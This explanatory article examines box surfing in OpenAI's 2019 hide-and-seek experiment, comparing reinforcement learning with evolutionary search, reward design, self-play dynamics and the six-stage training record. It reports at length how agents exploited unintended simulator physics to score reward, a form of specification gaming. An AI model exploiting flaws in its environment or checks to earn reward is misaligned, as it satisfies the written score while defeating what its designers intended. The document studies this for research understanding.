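# Physics exploits by OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, compared with the surprises of evolutionary search

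## The hide-and-seek game and the two kinds of search

Box surfing is a strategy that simulated agents learned in a hide-and-seek game that the artificial-intelligence company OpenAI built and studied in 2019. A seeker climbs a ramp onto a box, grips the box and pushes itself along. The box carries it to the hiders' shelter, where it can jump in over the wall. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* that the strategy surprised them.

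It is not obvious what allowed surfing, a move the environment's builders had not intended. The fault could lie in the reward (the number that training tries to increase), the rules about what an agent may do, or the program that simulates the physics. Descriptions of the experiment disagree. Baker and colleagues list surfing among small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, calls it a bug in the physics simulator. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways. In a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, the company attributed surfing to the agents' means of moving, which lets them push themselves even when they are off the ground.

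An environment exploit is a strategy that scores well by using something the simulated world allows but its designers did not intend. A physics exploit is an environment exploit that depends on how the world handles force, motion or contact, as box surfing does. Dharna and colleagues separate environment exploits from cases in which the reward itself is wrong. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may push things into the wrong cabinets. The fault there is in the reward, so the designer has to rewrite it, whereas the usual repair for an environment exploit is to change the world. They concede that the line is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task. A designer could stop box surfing by disabling the push or by penalizing seekers for using it, and the choice of repair would not settle whether the fault was in the environment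 or the reward.

### The rules

Each game, or episode, has one to three hiders and one to three seekers and lasts 240 time steps. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms. The layout varies randomly between episodes, so an agent cannot rely on memorising one good hiding place.

The agents are spheres. At each step, an agent can simultaneously push itself in some direction, turn, grip an object, and lock an object in place. Gripping binds the agent to the closest object until the agent lets go. A locked object stays in place until an agent on the team that locked it unlocks it. Gripping and locking work only on objects in front of the agent and within a small radius.

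An agent observes the positions and velocities of objects and other agents only if they lie inside a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocks the line of sight. Thirty range sensors around its body also give it rough information about what is nearby. It receives each agent's team and the time remaining in the preparation phase, which is the first 40% of the episode. During this phase, the seekers cannot move, while the hiders can run away or move objects.

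MuJoCo, a physics engine, determines what happens when an agent shoves a box. It takes the shapes, masses and forces at one moment and computes where everything will be a moment later, including the effects of collisions. The designers therefore never had to specify that a ramp gets an agent over a wall, or that a box in a doorway keeps seekers out, because both follow from the shapes and forces. The same physics may also allow actions that the designers learn about only when an agent performs them.

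### The reward

Baker and colleagues used a team reward. Everyone receives 0 during the preparation phase. At each step after that, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and every seeker receives the opposite. An agent that strays outside a square 18 metres across, which surrounds the play area, receives −10.

The preparation phase takes up 96 of the 240 steps, so only 144 count toward the score. Before penalties, a hider's total can range from −144 to +144, and a seeker's total is the same number with the sign reversed. If the hiders stay out of sight for 100 steps and a seeker sees one of them for the other 44, each hider ends on +56 and each seeker on −56. All hiders lose the same amount on a step when any of them is seen, whether the seeker sees one or three. One penalty for straying cancels ten steps of successful hiding.

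In the paper, the score accrues at every step and both teams can lock objects. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives different rules, in which seekers lose a point if they have found nobody by the end of the round and only hiders can lock objects. With step-by-step scoring, a seeker that breaks into a shelter with 100 steps left can gain ten times as much from it as one that breaks in with ten left, so seekers benefit greatly from getting in quickly.

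The reward doesn't include boxes or ramps, so an agent benefits from building, climbing or locking only through the effect on who sees whom. The reward also doesn't specify how a seeker should get its view, and in that narrow sense box surfing fully satisfied it.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher total reward. The learner, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number as its reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses some for breaking it. Nobody tells the robot how to hold the mug. Practice changes the agent's policy, the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. In hide-and-seek the policy is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. The default model had 1.6 million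 of these numbers.

Suppose a hider is beside a box early in the preparation phase, and its policy gives a 10% probability to gripping it. A second network, the critic, has learned to predict the remaining reward, and it predicts −20 from this position. The hider happens to grip the box, drags it into a doorway and then collects +10. The outcome is 30 better than predicted, so training adjusts the policy to make gripping more likely in similar situations. If the outcome had been worse than predicted, training would have made gripping less likely.

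Baker and colleagues applied the same principle using an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits each adjustment. Once the probability in the example has risen by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, that piece of experience no longer pushes it higher during the current update. Each adjustment also draws on 64,000 short stretches of play, so one lucky accident has little effect. Training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step. A point 96 steps ahead, the length of the preparation phase, still counts for about 0.83 of a point now, so training can reinforce work that hiders do before scoring begins.

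In self-play, agents train against copies or versions of themselves. Quanta Magazine cites an early success, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM. It played older versions of itself, and after more than a million games its moves rivalled those of the best human players. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all the agents shared one policy network. Each agent ran it separately on its own observations, which included the team it was on.

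In self-play, a learner faces opponents of about its own strength, and those opponents keep changing. A fort that earns hiders close to +144 against seekers that can only run around may earn them a negative total once the seekers can climb. The task has become harder, even though the reward formula has stayed the same.

### Evolutionary algorithms

"We aren't doing evolution in this environment," Baker told Quanta Magazine, though he saw analogous patterns. Researchers do run evolution on computers, but it works differently from the way the hide-and-seek agents were trained.

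An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it through replication, variation and selection. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain how little this takes. To replicate a candidate, the program copies a piece of data. To vary it, the program changes parts of the copy at random. Selection usually relies on a fitness function, a score that decides which candidates the program copies and varies next. (Some digital evolution does without one: programs compete for memory or processor time, and those that manage to copy themselves persist.)

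Their example is a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls. The search might start with a hundred controllers, each a list of random numbers that set the timing of the robot's legs. With most of them the robot falls at once, but with one it staggers 30 centimetres. The algorithm copies that controller and the next best ones, changes a few numbers in each copy and tests the new batch, where the best may reach 50 centimetres. Repeated over many generations, this can produce a walk without anyone needing to know why one controller beat another.

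The hide-and-seek training used the rewards within an episode to judge individual actions. An evolutionary algorithm of the kind used for walking robots gives each controller a single score for the whole trial, then keeps or discards the entire controller. But the similarity between the methods matters more for explaining where unforeseen strategies come from. Both methods receive information about the designer's intentions only through the score and the simulated world. A robot that lurches two metres scores the same as one that strides two metres, and a seeker that sees a hider from the top of a sliding box earns the same reward as one that sees it through a door.

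Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and they stress that it is subjective. Calling box surfing unforeseen therefore describes the expectations of the people who built the game as well as the search. A team that had spent an afternoon considering what happens when an agent pushes itself while gripping the box under its feet might have predicted it. Lehman and colleagues caution against this kind of reasoning, however, because people tend to overestimate afterwards how predictable an event was.

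### Why designers of robot swarms search for rules

A robot swarm is a group of relatively simple robots with no central control, each acting on what it can sense for itself. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (Kuckling, 2023) explains that swarms are difficult to design because people state what they want from the group but can program only the individual robots. Someone who wants forty robots to gather in one spot must find a rule for one robot and then predict how forty robots following that rule will interact. The most common approach is to write the rule by hand and refine it through trial and error, which takes time and money and depends heavily on the designer's skill.

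Evolutionary swarm robotics uses an evolutionary algorithm for the search instead. The algorithm proposes a control rule, a simulation runs that rule on every robot in the group, and a fitness function scores what the group achieves. The resulting rule is called an evolved swarm controller, and each robot runs it using its own local sensing.

*Evolving aggregation behaviours in multi-robot systems with binary sensors* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes robots that gather using a single yes-or-no sensor, which detects whether another robot is directly in the line of sight. A complete controller for a two-wheeled robot without memory is then four numbers: the left and right wheel speeds for each reading. The researchers tested one memoryless controller and one with memory on 20 real robots, and on average 86–89% of the robots ended up in a single cluster within ten minutes.

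In a follow-up, the same group looked for the best four numbers by grid search instead of evolution, trying combinations at regular intervals across the whole range. Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, found that a robot should turn on the spot when it sees another robot and otherwise drive backwards in a circle. In 30 trials with 40 real robots, 98.6% of the robots gathered in one cluster. The proof that the rule always works covers only two robots, and the evidence for larger groups comes from simulations and trials. Steinberg and Solovey (2025), in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, have since shown limits to what robots this simple can guarantee.

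To measure how scattered the robots were, Gauci and colleagues added up the squared distances of all the robots from the centre of the group and divided by four times the square of a robot's radius. Lower scores are better. Two robots that touch score 0.5, and the same two with their centres ten radii apart score 12.5. The measure matches exactly what the designers wanted from the group, and nothing in it suggests reversing in circles. The search succeeded by finding a rule that nobody would have guessed, and finding such rules is much of the reason for searching automatically.

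A person still has to write the fitness function, and Kuckling counts writing a good one among the field's unsolved problems. If the score for gathering were 1 when all forty robots touch and 0 otherwise, practically every early candidate would score 0, and selection would have no basis for choosing between them. Researchers call this the bootstrapping problem. A score that rises with each robot's number of neighbours avoids it but leads to another problem, called deception. The robots may soon form several small, tight clusters. A robot that leaves its cluster to look for others lowers the score at first, so the search can get stuck there. Designers usually avoid both problems by building their own knowledge of the task into the score, which makes the method depend on their expertise again.

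General principles for designing swarms are still lacking, according to *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), and current work draws on both kinds of search. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) treat a swarm's exploration of buildings as a reinforcement-learning problem with a reward function. They then start from a navigation policy for an individual robot and use evolutionary methods to adjust the numbers in its network. They tried two such methods, and the swarms produced by one visited 36.2% more regions than those produced by the other.

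## What theory predicts when learners adapt to each other

In hide-and-seek, the problem changes during training because a seeker's score depends on what the hiders do, and the hiders are learning too, whereas a fitness function for robots that gather objects sets the same problem in every generation. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls the sequence of challenges that learners create for one another an autocurriculum. The paper is a manifesto and reports no new experiment. Baker and colleagues borrowed the word for the title of their hide-and-seek paper.

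The manifesto opens with a person alone at a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after that there is nothing left to learn. When a second player places white stones that get in the way, the game has enough depth for people to study it for millennia.

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. In hide-and-seek, a seeker wastes time dragging a ramp when the hiders are in the open, but the ramp becomes its way in once they are behind walls. Researchers usually treat exploration as giving up some reward to try something new. Leibo and colleagues argue that a learner can reach new situations while only trying to score, because the other players have changed which actions score. They call this exploration by exploitation.

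A challenge changes which behaviours are worth learning, but the learner still has to discover them. Getting over a wall takes a particular sequence of pushes, turns and grips, and Leibo and colleagues accept that complex useful behaviour hardly ever appears by chance. They claim that opponents that change their behaviour can make a learner abandon a mediocre habit it would otherwise have kept indefinitely.

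### Challenges from opponents and from teammates

Leibo and colleagues call challenges that come from opponents exogenous. They use endogenous for challenges that arise inside a group when its members compete or fail to coordinate. For example, herders who share a pasture compete because each gains by grazing more, and together they ruin the grass.

The team reward in hide-and-seek removes that conflict because every hider gets the same reward for hiding, but hiders can still fail to coordinate. For example, two hiders may reach for the same box and leave a doorway open. If one starts to block the left door reliably, the other's best move becomes blocking the right door, even though the seekers haven't changed. A division of labour among hiders could therefore come from pressure by the seekers, adjustment within the team, or both, and observing it doesn't show which.

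### An invented game that settles, and one that cycles

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration, but the strategies resemble those that Baker and colleagues observed. Each entry is the hiders' total for one game, and the seekers' total is the negative of it.

| Hiders' strategy | Seekers chase | Seekers use a ramp | Seekers surf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | −60 | −50 | −40 |
| Build a fort | +100 | −40 | −20 |
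| Lock the ramps, then build | +90 | +80 | −30 |
| Lock everything, then build | +70 | +70 | +60 |

Suppose the two sides take turns, and each switches to its best response, the strategy that scores highest against the other side's current one. Hiders who run from chasing seekers get −60, so they switch to building a fort and get +100. The seekers respond by using ramps, which lowers the hiders' score to −40. The hiders then lock the ramps (+80), the seekers surf (−30), and the hiders lock everything (+60). The switching stops there, because seekers who went back to chasing or ramps would raise the hiders' score to +70, and hiders who did anything else against surfing would score below zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

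Surfing is available from the start, but against hiders who run, it is the seekers' worst choice, earning them +40 when chasing earns +60. By locking the ramps, the hiders make surfing worth learning, because it then earns the seekers +30 while chasing earns −90 and using ramps earns −80. Baker and colleagues think new strategies would also run out in their real game. They call its strategy space inherently bounded and doubt that it holds more than the six stages they saw.

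If locking everything takes so long that the hiders have no time to build, the last row becomes −70, +40 and +60. Play runs as before until the hiders lock everything, but the seekers then do best by chasing them, since they have no fort. The hiders return to the fort, the seekers return to the ramp, and the cycle repeats forever, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The hiders' totals begin with the same six numbers in both versions: −60, +100, −40, +80, −30, +60. Someone who watched only that far would see each new strategy defeat the last, but could not tell whether the series was about to end, continue or repeat.

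The second game's equilibrium requires randomness. Hiders who build a plain fort in about 37% of games, lock the ramps in 15% and lock everything in 48% average about +17 whatever the seekers do. The alternating best responses described earlier never settle into this mix. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports proofs that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where the players have perfect information, and notes that it may oscillate in other games. The proofs do not cover hide-and-seek, because its agents see only what is in front of them.

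### Ranked games and circular games

A game is transitive if beating a player implies beating everyone that player beats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition that makes the idea measurable. Write φ(v, w) for the result when policy v plays policy w, positive if v wins. In a transitive game every policy has a rating f, and

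φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a purely cyclic game, each policy's wins and losses against all the others cancel out. "Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-Sum Games" proves that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Hide-and-seek becomes symmetric if two policies play twice, swapping roles between games, and each adds up its scores. Take three policies from the invented tables. The Chaser builds a fort when it hides and chases when it seeks, the Climber locks the ramps and uses ramps, and the Surfer locks everything and surfs. In the first version, the Climber beats the Chaser by 130, the Surfer beats the Climber by 100, and the Surfer beats the Chaser by 90. A policy's rating is its average result against all three, counting itself as a draw, which gives −73 for the Chaser, +10 for the Climber and +63 for the Surfer. Each result differs by 47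 points from the gap between the two ratings, and these differences form a cycle. The Climber does better than the ratings predict against the Chaser, the Surfer does better against the Climber, and the Chaser does better against the Surfer. The Surfer still beats the Chaser because its rating advantage of 137 is much larger than 47.

In the second version, the circular part grows to 83 points and the Surfer's rating advantage over the Chaser shrinks to 33, so the Chaser wins by 50. One slow defence was enough to turn the ranking into a cycle. The first game already had a circular part, but its final ranking did not show it.

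In self-play, a learner that trains against its current self only has to beat that version. Doing so makes it better against everyone in a transitive game, but Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a cyclic game it can improve against one opponent and get worse against another, with no overall gain.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with few ways to play superbly or to lose to everyone, and very many mediocre strategies that beat one another in cycles. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. This is less worrying than the number suggests, because those strategies use their early moves to identify themselves and then win or lose on purpose, which an ordinary learner has no reason to do. In experiments closer to practice, they sampled about a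 thousand players for each of a range of games and ran a simple learning rule in which each new player had to beat a stored population on average. With small populations, the rule cycled in all the real games. Above a critical population size, it reached the best strategies in almost every case.

The main hide-and-seek runs trained one shared policy network, and Baker and colleagues used each stretch of play for at most four optimisation steps, which kept the training data recent. According to the spinning-top account, such training could easily cycle unless the part of the game it passes through is mostly transitive. Nobody has measured how transitive the different parts of hide-and-seek are.

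### How arms races fail

In 1979, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs listed several ways an arms race between species can turn out, and Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote their list in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. One side may drive the other extinct, one may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own, both may get stuck at a local optimum, or the race may cycle endlessly.

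Cycling occurs in nature. In co-evolution, a candidate's fitness depends on others that are also evolving, and Cartlidge's thesis on the subject, *Rules of Engagement* (2004), describes the example of the side-blotched lizard. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak in to mate with the orange-throated males' females. Over six years, the three types rose and fell in turn. Cycling can also occur without rich physics, and Watson and Pollack (2001) produced it in simple games played with numbers in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*.

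Forgetting can make learners cycle through the same strategies even when those strategies have a clear ranking. If seekers give up surfing because every box is locked, hiders no longer lose anything by leaving a box unlocked, and later training can overwrite the habit of locking. Surfing then works again. The common remedy is to include older opponents in training, but learners can adapt too narrowly to those opponents. Simione and Nolfi report that predator and prey robots evolved against an archive of all past champions did better and better against those champions, yet ended up less effective than robots evolved without the archive.

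That result calls for distinguishing local progress (against current opponents) from historical progress (against past ones) and global progress (against all possible ones). In 2019, Simione and Nolfi wrote that earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress, and presented a method that achieved it by discarding variations that helped only against current opponents. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared four methods of choosing opponents for such robots. All four produced global progress in the long run, and a version of the 2019 method did best. The risk of endless cycling therefore depends on how opponents are chosen, and designers can reduce it.

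An arms race also fails when one side wins too thoroughly, which Cartlidge calls disengagement. If hiders build a perfect fort in every game, each seeker gets −144 whatever it does. As in the bootstrapping problem, selection can't favor any seeker over another, so the seekers drift at random. Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because no action turns out better than predicted.

The training signal weakens well before that extreme. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the Elo model from chess, in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. This product is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%, so the same improvement in rating produces a signal about 250 times weaker. Self-play usually keeps opponents close in strength, but in hide-and-seek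 one role can still get far ahead of the other, because sharing a network does not make hiding and seeking equally easy.

### Credit for actions and scores for whole candidates

The predictions so far don't depend on how the learners learn. Leibo and colleagues use one term, "adaptive unit", for both an evolving species and a reinforcement-learning agent because both respond to challenges. But evolution and reinforcement learning use different information to find a response.

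Policy-gradient methods, the family to which Proximal Policy Optimization belongs, adjust the policy's numbers θ in the direction

g = E[ Âₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ].

The first factor, Âₜ, is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than predicted (30 in the earlier example of the hider and the box). The second factor is the change in θ that makes action aₜ more likely after observation oₜ. E is the average over many moments of play.

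Baker and colleagues built the advantage from the critic's errors of prediction. At each step the error is

δₜ = rₜ + 0.998 · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where r is the reward and V(s) the critic's prediction from state s. The advantage adds the current error to all later ones within a limited window, and multiplies each by a further 0.948 for every step of delay. An error 10 steps later counts for 59%, and one 96 steps later for 0.6%. A hider that locks a ramp early in the preparation phase would therefore get almost no direct credit when the seekers fail to climb in. It depends on the critic to recognise that a locked ramp is good. If the critic's prediction rises from +20 to +26 at the moment of locking, the error is about +5.9 and the credit arrives at once. An untrained critic gives no such help, so long preparations should be hard to discover at first and much easier to refine later.

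Selection uses far less. In the rule that Simione and Nolfi used, a parent θ produces a copy with random changes ε, and the copy replaces the parent if

F(θ + ε) ≥ F(θ),

where F is the total score. Evolution strategies, a related method, also use the size of the difference. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, test n randomly altered copies of a policy and update it by

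θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where σ is the size of the alterations and α the size of the step. Take a single number in the network, equal to 1.0, and try 1.1 and 0.9 (so σ is 0.1 and ε is +1 and −1). If the first copy scores 30 and the second 10, the sum is 20, and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives 100. With α at 0.001, the number moves to 1.1. Nothing in the calculation refers to any single action.

Suppose a hider locks a ramp, which gains 30 points, and later wanders out of the fort, which loses 50. Evolutionary selection acts on the total, which is 20 points lower, so it rejects the whole candidate, including the ramp-locking. A policy gradient with an accurate critic makes the locking more likely and the wandering less likely. Evolution should therefore be worse at picking out one good action from a poor game, and it needs many games to average out luck.

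Delayed rewards, on the other hand, don't hamper evolution. A point at step 240 counts as much as a point at step 97, and no critic has to connect it to its cause. Salimans and colleagues show that in the simplest policy-gradient method, the variance of the gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, so a game of 240 steps has about ten times the variance of one of 24. The variance of their evolution-strategies estimate doesn't depend on length in this way. Discounting and critics reduce the noise for policy gradients, at the risk of bias when actions have long-lasting effects. However, evolution strategies test random directions in the space of all the policy's parameters, so they need many tests on hard problems with many relevant dimensions.

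The methods also differ in how they try new behaviour. A policy gradient varies single actions. If a trick needs ten unusual actions in a row and the policy gives each a probability of 10%, the trick occurs once in ten billion attempts. If it needs three, it occurs once in a thousand. Evolution varies the policy itself, so changing one number can make a robot lean, turn or push in the same odd way throughout an episode. Evolution should therefore be more likely to find strange habits that earn reward only when kept up. Salimans and colleagues did see ways of walking with evolution strategies that never appeared with a policy-gradient method.

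The autocurriculum may largely explain how seekers discovered box surfing. A seeker drags a box across the floor by gripping it and pushing. If a seeker that has learned to drag boxes and climb ramps gets on top of a box, the same habit makes it surf. Earlier contests can therefore shorten the sequence of actions that a seeker must find by chance.

The two methods overlap. *Variance Reduction for Evolutionary Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (Tang, Choromanski and Kucukelbir, 2019) shows that policy-gradient calculations, which use the step-by-step structure of a task, can also estimate the update for evolution strategies. Bowen Baker said his team was not "doing evolution" but saw analogous patterns. He told Quanta Magazine that a newly learned skill is like a beneficial mutation, which one side keeps and the other has to adapt to. The comparison fits the pressure between the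 teams better than it fits how the agents learned, because their training assigned credit to individual actions.

### The written score in the simulator as built

Both methods climb the same quantity:

J(θ) = E[ Σ r(sₜ) ], where sₜ₊₁ = S(sₜ, aₜ).

Here r is the reward as written and S is the simulator as programmed, including any mistakes. (Discounting changes only the weights in the sum.) No term represents the designer's intention. If S lets a seeker move a box while standing on it, the resulting games are ordinary data, because neither update rule checks whether a game is legitimate.

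Neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary search is guaranteed to find every exploit, or the best one. Both improve by making small changes to their current solutions, so an exploitable fault that no candidate encounters has no effect. The formulas predict that training will strengthen an exploit once agents have found it by chance and it earns more reward than their previous behavior. Whether they find it depends on the kind of variation, the skills they already have and the opponents they face.

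Opponents can also make an exploit stop working. When seekers gain from a fault in the simulator, the hiders lose the same amount, so training pushes the hiders towards a defence if the rules allow one. For example, hiders could lock boxes to stop seekers surfing on them. A fault with no possible defence would lead to disengagement. When a swarm evolves alone under a fixed fitness function, no opponent loses from its exploits, so selection will keep an exploit until a better strategy evolves or a person changes the fitness function or the simulator.

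## The training record: six stages of strategy

In theory, an arms race between hiders and seekers could end, continue or cycle back through earlier strategies. In the main hide-and-seek experiment, it went through six stages. Baker and colleagues report the number of episodes before each new strategy up to box surfing, and Quanta Magazine reports the number for the last one. At 240 time steps per episode, the whole sequence took about 110 billion steps.

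| Stage | Team that changed | Episodes so far | Time steps so far | Episodes since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start | – | – |
| Building forts | Hiders | 25 million | 6 billion | 25 million |
| Using ramps | Seekers | 100 million | 24 billion | 75 million |
| Locking the ramps | Hiders | 110 million | 26 billion | 10 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | 91 billion | 270 million |
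| Locking every box | Hiders | 458 million | 110 billion | 78 million |

These counts are approximate. Quanta puts box surfing at almost 390 million episodes. Baker and colleagues report that training with their default settings reached ramp locking after 132.3 million episodes, a fifth more than the table gives. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that Baker said the games took five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel. At that rate, the agents finished more than a thousand games per second.

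### From running to locked ramps

At first, the agents ran back and forth with no apparent purpose. Then the hiders learned to run away, and the seekers learned to chase them.

Running is a weak defence against a seeker that chases well, because the hiders have only the existing walls and objects for cover. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to spend the preparation phase building. They pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them so the seekers could not drag them away.

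A closed fort makes chasing almost worthless, since the seekers can circle it for the rest of the game without seeing anyone. They took another 75 million episodes to learn to push a ramp against the fort, climb it and jump in.

The hiders responded after 10 million more episodes. They moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there or, in other games that Quanta illustrates, took the ramps into the fort with them. By then they had been moving and locking boxes for 85 million episodes, so they mostly had to apply old skills to a new object. That may be why this change came faster than any other.

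Forts and ramps have also appeared outside OpenAI's version of the game. *AgentGarten* (2026), whose agents see only first-person images generated by a neural network, reports a hider blocking an entrance with a panel and a seeker using a ramp to climb an inner wall.

### How a seeker surfs

Locking the ramps did not shut the seekers out of a fort, although it seemed to, because an agent can still climb a ramp that is locked in place. The boxes are too high to climb from the floor, but the hiders left spare boxes loose. A seeker could bring one to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena and use the ramp to climb onto it.

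Baker and colleagues describe one such game. A seeker drags a loose box to the edge of the play area and leaves it beside a locked ramp. A seeker then climbs the ramp and gets onto the box. It grips the box beneath it and pushes itself towards the fort, and the box carries it to the wall, where it drops inside with the hiders. A surfing seeker may start to score before it arrives, because it can see over walls from the top of a box.

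A person standing on a crate cannot drive it steadily across a floor by pushing with their feet, because the crate pushes back equally and the two forces cancel for the person and crate together. The simulated agents have no feet, and their movement action applies a force directly to the body, as if someone outside the arena were pulling the seeker on a rope. This works whether or not the agent is on the ground.

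The grip passes that force on to the box. When an agent grips a box, the simulator welds the two together at whatever distance and angle they had at that moment. Write F for the agent's push, R for the friction between box and floor, and m and M for the masses of agent and box. If the push is stronger than the friction, the pair accelerates at

a = (F − R) / (m + M).

F is zero for the person on the crate because their push comes from inside the pair, whereas the seeker's push comes from outside it. The seeker's push also comes from outside when it drags a box while standing on the floor, but this looks like ordinary walking and pulling, so watching the earlier stages would not have revealed the difference.

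To surf, a seeker has to move a box to the ramp, let go, climb the ramp, get onto the box, grip it and push in the right direction. The seekers took 270 million episodes after ramp locking to learn this, 59% of the whole record. They already knew some of the parts, since they had been moving and climbing ramps since about episode 100 million. The delay fits the idea that earlier skills shorten a search, but it doesn't show how much longer the search would have taken without them.

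The hiders responded by locking every box before building the fort, which left the seekers nothing to ride. They needed 78 million episodes to learn this, nearly eight times as many as they had needed for the ramps, even though they had known how to lock boxes for most of the training. One possible reason is that locking every box takes more work. There are only two ramps but up to nine boxes, and a lone hider trying to lock all eleven objects during the preparation phase would have fewer than nine steps for each, including the time to reach it.

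### How the researchers identified the stages

Baker and colleagues plotted how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked in three training runs, both during the preparation phase and over the whole game. The seekers can't move during the preparation phase, so any rise in box movement or locking then must be caused by the hiders. Ramp movement after the seekers are released suggests that they are using the ramps, and a rise in locked ramps suggests that the hiders are defending against this.

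OpenAI notes that the total distance an object moves does not show its direction. A seeker that drags a box to a ramp and one that rides a box to a fort could both add ten metres to the same total, so someone has to watch the games to tell the two behaviours apart.

*Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) checked OpenAI's stage labels with a method that did not use them. OpenAI had published saved policies with labels for the first four stages. The researchers recorded 100 games for each of these stages, in a version with two hiders, two seekers, three boxes and one ramp. They shuffled the 400 recordings together and trained a model to compress each one into a few numbers from which it could reconstruct the agents' actions. Games with similar behaviour end up with similar numbers.

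The resulting clusters matched OpenAI's labels well, which is good evidence that the labels correspond to real differences in play. Ramp locking was slightly more similar to fort building than to ramp use, although ramp use came between the two in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that this is because the seekers struggle to find the hiders during both fort building and ramp locking. The four policies came from different points in training, so the test doesn't show how abruptly the stages changed, and it stops before box surfing.

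The reward would have been a poor guide to the stages. If both teams improve equally, neither team's reward changes. OpenAI points out that the reward therefore may not show whether both teams are improving evenly or have stagnated. Ratings such as Elo can show that agents now beat their earlier versions, but not whether they found a new strategy or got better at an old one. Omidshafiei and colleagues observe that the reward curve in hide-and-seek stays smooth even when behaviour changes substantially.

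At the last stage, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock every box. Baker and colleagues' statistics show this new defence, but someone looking only at the reward would conclude that the hiders were getting worse.

The hiders' average score can fall even while their defence is working. In an invented example, hiders average +60 in games without successful surfing and −30 in games with it. At first the seekers surf successfully in 20% of games, so the hiders average +42 overall. Later the seekers try it in 60% of games, but locked boxes stop half of the attempts, so they succeed in 30%. The hiders' average drops to +33. Without the defence, it would have dropped to +6.

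### Teams of hiders

Baker and colleagues offer a comparison of team sizes as evidence that hiders share the work. Two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and three locked 36% more.

These increases are modest for two or three times as many hiders. If a single hider locked 4 boxes, two would lock 5 in total and three about 5.4. The average per hider would fall from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1.8. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the arena has a limited number of boxes.

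The figures show that extra hiders get more done, but they are weaker evidence that hiders adjust to what their teammates are doing. Two hiders that each went to the nearest box and ignored each other would also lock more boxes than one, as long as they started in different places. A better test would count how often two teammates go for the same box, and compare that with how often two hiders do so when each is recorded playing alone in the same layout. If teammates went for the same box less often, they would have to be responding to each other.

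### The expected end at stage four

According to Quanta, none of the first four strategies surprised Baker and colleagues, and after the fourth, ramp locking, they suspected that the training had run its course. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. "We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Benson.

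If the researchers had stopped at 200 million episodes, they would have reported four strategies, none of them surprising. The fifth, box surfing, took more than twice as much further training as the first four combined, so a long period without a new strategy is poor evidence that the agents have found everything the game allows. Benson puts the total at nearly 500 million games, which leaves at most about 40 million after the hiders reached the sixth stage by learning to lock every box. The agents had earlier gone more than six times as long between stages, so Baker and colleagues' doubt that the game holds further stages must be based mainly on how few objects and actions it offers.

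Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods in the hide-and-seek work and doubted its usefulness. He asked in Quanta whether the result should "surprise us after Dota and StarCraft", two competitive video games. OpenAI's agents had beaten a professional team at Dota 2 in April 2019, and by October a program from the AI company DeepMind ranked above 99.8% of human players at StarCraft II.

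Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, replied that this game had given the agents room to grow. He thought they had taught themselves to make tools instead of just learning to win. He also found it hard to imagine an agent trained on Dota or Go going on to solve real-world tasks.

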